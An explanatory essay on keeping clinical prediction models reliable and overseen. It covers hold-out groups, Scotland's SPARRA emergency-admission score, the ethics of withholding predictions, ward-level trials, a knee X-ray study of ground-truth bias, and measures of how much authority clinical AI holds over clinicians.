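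Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how many women should go without a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. A larger group makes the next version of the score more accurate but leaves more women without the current version. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. Going without the score would lead to at most a few dozen extra cases in this group, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population. The researchers did not have the original records, so they used published averages and artificial data.

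Smaller populations have to hold out a larger share of their patients. Under the researchers' usual assumption about how accuracy improves with data, the best size for the hold-out group grows with the square root of the population. A population a hundredth as large therefore needs a group a tenth as large, which raises the share held out from 2.6% to 26%. A single hospital might find this unacceptable and have to share a hold-out group with others.

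The researchers also prove that hold-out groups limit the harm from inaccurate scores. If the population grows 1,000-fold, the total harm can grow only 100-fold with a hold-out group, as long as developers also update more often. The harm grows at least 1,000-fold if they never update or if they retrain on contaminated records. The proof assumes that patients' true risk keeps changing, that a more accurate score does more good, and that going without a score harms each patient only to a limited extent. The researchers concede that other methods might do better where developers can observe more about how clinicians respond.

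A hold-out group can also become contaminated. Nurses who have learned which signs set off a flag may respond to the same signs in patients whose flags they can't see. Assigning whole wards to the group would reduce this problem, as long as staff did not move between wards.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service has faced this problem on a national scale without a hold-out group. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission) predicts who will need emergency hospital care within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use it to decide whom to follow more closely. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from 4.8 million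 people's records covering 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see version 3's predictions.

Suppose version 3 estimates a patient's risk at 40%, and extra care from her GP lowers it to 25%. Version 4, trained on such patients, estimates the risk at 25%. If it simply replaced version 3, GPs would see the lower figure and might withdraw the care that had produced it. Liley and colleagues could not estimate how common this is, because there was no group of patients whose GPs lacked access to the score.

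They propose giving GPs the higher of the two scores, here 40%. This protects patients from underestimates but makes calibration slightly worse. It is a sensible stopgap, but it would be hard to repeat. If version 5 were added and GPs were given the highest of the three scores, a patient's score could never fall below the version 3 figure, even if a new treatment had made her condition much less dangerous.

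The missing comparison also makes it harder to tell how much better version 4 is. Its AUC was 0.80, against 0.78 for version 3, and about 4,000 more of the 50,000 people it ranked highest went on to have an emergency admission or die. But whenever a GP used version 3 to prevent an admission, its prediction appeared wrong in the records, which may explain some of version 4's advantage. A hold-out group of 50,000 people, about 1% of those with scores, would have had roughly 4,500 emergency admissions or deaths in a year, enough at least to check both versions' calibration.

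### Is it fair to withhold a prediction?

The obvious objection to a hold-out group is that some patients lose a benefit so that others can have a better model later. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take this objection seriously in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, although some of them also worked on the proofs and the Scottish score. They add that patients would reasonably expect their doctor to use any available score, so a doctor who doesn't mention the hold-out group may not be fully truthful.

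Their main reply is that every option harms someone. If developers never update the model, or retrain it on contaminated records, everyone eventually gets worse predictions. A hold-out group limits the harm to a few people, who can still get every treatment.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but give an unrepresentative group. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random would treat neighbours alike, but care would depend on where patients live. Choosing individuals at random without asking them would give the best data but be the hardest to justify.

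Chislett and colleagues find a hold-out group easier to defend for the Scottish score than for a sepsis alert, because an emergency admission is rarely imminent and GPs consider many things besides the score. They say a hold-out group for a sepsis alert would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Unfortunately, a bad update is also most dangerous in the systems where withholding a prediction would do the most harm.

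The objection to withholding a sepsis alert assumes that the alert helps patients. When the hypothetical hospital first installed its alert, nobody knew whether it helped, and withholding it from half the wards would have been an ordinary trial. Three years later the alert is part of the protocol, so the same comparison would look like denying patients standard care, even though the hospital still has no good evidence that the alert works. A hospital that wants a fair comparison should therefore start one before giving the system any formal authority.

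### Randomizing wards and hospitals

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which wards, teams or hospitals use the model and then compare patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials because they measure the overall effect of using the model, including how clinicians respond to it. The trial would show harm if the model became more accurate by causing deaths it had predicted, and benefit if it looked inaccurate because it prevented deaths it had predicted.

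The trials need many patients because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If differences between wards account for just 1% of the variation in outcomes, 10,000 patients on 20 equal wards provide as much information as about 1,700 patients randomized individually.

Trials are also slow. Balcarcel and colleagues note that planning, enrolment, analysis and publication can take several years. If the hypothetical vendor retrains its model every year and a trial takes three years, the results will apply to a version that the vendor has since replaced three times.

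A hospital network could instead test the practice of updating. Some hospitals would keep the original model while others received every new version, as in the Netflix experiment. Comparing the two groups would show whether the updates as a group helped patients, and the result would not go out of date with each new version. The hospitals would still have to test each release, because the comparison would not show whether the latest version was bad. If a third group of hospitals had no model, their records could also serve as a hold-out group.

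### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

An ordinary model predicts what will happen under the care patients usually get, so its predictions go out of date when that care changes. A model can instead predict what would happen under a particular treatment, which researchers call prediction under intervention. In the ECMO case, such a model would give the transplant patients a 9% chance of survival with ECMO and, if nobody survives without it, a 0% chance without it. The hospital could then base its decision on the benefit of treatment instead of the patient's overall chance of survival. Neither figure would need to change if clinicians began to treat fewer of these patients.

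Both figures are hard to estimate. The best data come from randomized trials. With ordinary records, developers have to assume that they know everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave ECMO mainly to patients who looked strong but didn't record how strong they looked, the model would overestimate the benefit.

These models also can't learn about treatments that nobody gives. Once a hospital stops offering ECMO to transplant patients, any estimate of their survival with ECMO depends entirely on old records. The method prevents developers from mistaking the effect of a policy for the nature of a disease, but it needs some variation in treatment.

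### Checking against an independent standard

For some tasks, experts can judge the right answer without knowing what the system said. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much can depend on such independent judgments. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI model's help and once without. The images came from a public repository whose labels the researchers had also used to train the model. They scored the students against those labels, and also asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images too unclear to call.

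In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means students were right more often with the AI. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Standard | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository labels | The 27 clear ones | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel | The 27 clear ones | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, unclear images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
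| Panel, unclear images counted as arthritis | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as judged by the repository labels. On the clear images, as judged by the panel, it raised their accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. But the choice of labels hardly mattered for the clear images, since the second and third rows are almost the same. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 unclear images, where the AI steered students towards the repository's answer.

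The study doesn't prove that the panel was right. Its members often disagreed, and they may have graded more severely than the people who labelled the repository. The study used so few images, and had no clinicians among its readers, that it provides little evidence about how much AI helps doctors. The AI also hadn't altered the repository labels. The study is still a useful warning that a system can look helpful when people are only learning to reproduce the labels it was trained on.

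The invented hospital could use an independent standard to find the sepsis cases that its system misses. It might ask clinicians who can't see the flags to examine 300 randomly chosen unflagged patients each year and order the necessary tests. Reviewing charts afterwards would not be enough, since a chart can't contain the result of a test that nobody ordered. The clinicians would find about seven cases, from which the hospital could estimate that the system misses between 80 and 420 a year. The range is wide, but routine records might not reveal the missed cases at all.

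### Measuring authority itself

These methods all measure how well a system works or how it affects patients. A hospital also needs to know how much the system influences clinicians' decisions, which accuracy figures don't show. Four measures would capture most of that influence.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often clinicians reject the output | It falls if overriding becomes more trouble | Hospital and record vendor |
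| Share of cases decided before the advice appears | How often clinicians form their own view | A hasty first answer counts as a decision | Hospital, if the software asks for a first answer |
| Unaided performance | What clinicians could do if the system failed | They may try harder in a test than at work | Hospital or training body |
| Steps taken without review | How much takes effect before anyone examines it | A signature may not mean that anyone looked | Hospital, record vendor or maker |

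The knee study shows why the second measure matters. In the AI session, students had to give their own answer before they saw the model's. Their final answers agreed with the AI's 66% of the time, but they changed their answers in fewer than 10% of cases, so most of the agreement came from students who had already reached the same answer. An override rate alone would not distinguish this kind of agreement from heavy reliance on the AI.

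The same first answers also measure unaided performance. Before seeing the AI's answer, students were right 60.4% of the time, the same rate as in the session without AI. A hospital could measure this every year on a random sample of cases. A fall in accuracy would be an early warning that clinicians were losing skill or leaving the work to the system, though the hospital would need further checks to tell which. Asking for a first answer in every case would take too long on a busy ward and could delay treatment in an emergency.

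Counting the steps a system takes without review would show how much formal authority it has. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, physicians will not review 90–95% of renewals in the final phase. For the hypothetical sepsis flag, the hospital would count the blood tests the software ordered and the treatments begun under the protocol before a clinician had considered whether the patient needed them.

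The hospital is best placed to compile these figures because only it knows both what the software did and what its own rules required of staff. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose that hospitals set up units to monitor AI, modelled on the teams that already track infections and other problems. These units would use control charts, which plot a figure over time and mark how much it normally varies, so that staff can tell a real change from chance. The proposal covers a model's performance, but the same charts would work for override rates. Such a unit should not report only to the committee that decides how much authority the system gets. Small hospitals would probably need to share a unit.

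Hospitals and developers publish only patchy information today. Research teams have reported how often clinicians confirmed sepsis alerts or agreed with warnings in Toronto, and Utah asks companies to publish disagreement rates. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used guideline for reporting prediction models, does not require developers to report how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect a model's later performance. Davis and colleagues found few established practices even for monitoring accuracy. Legal duties to monitor a device don't fill this gap if they cover only its performance.

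A hospital could test the fifth premise on itself by comparing the system's influence with the number of independent checks. In its first year, the invented hospital had four largely uncontaminated records of flagged patients for every flag that nurses acted on. By the fourth year, it had almost none. Examining 300 random unflagged patients would provide about one independent check for every four flags, but it would not show what happens to flagged patients without treatment.

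Hardt's condition for copied labels allows the checks to grow more slowly than the system's influence, within a limit. The hospital could therefore require that anyone who proposes giving the flag more authority also state where the next year's independent cases will come from and who will pay for them.
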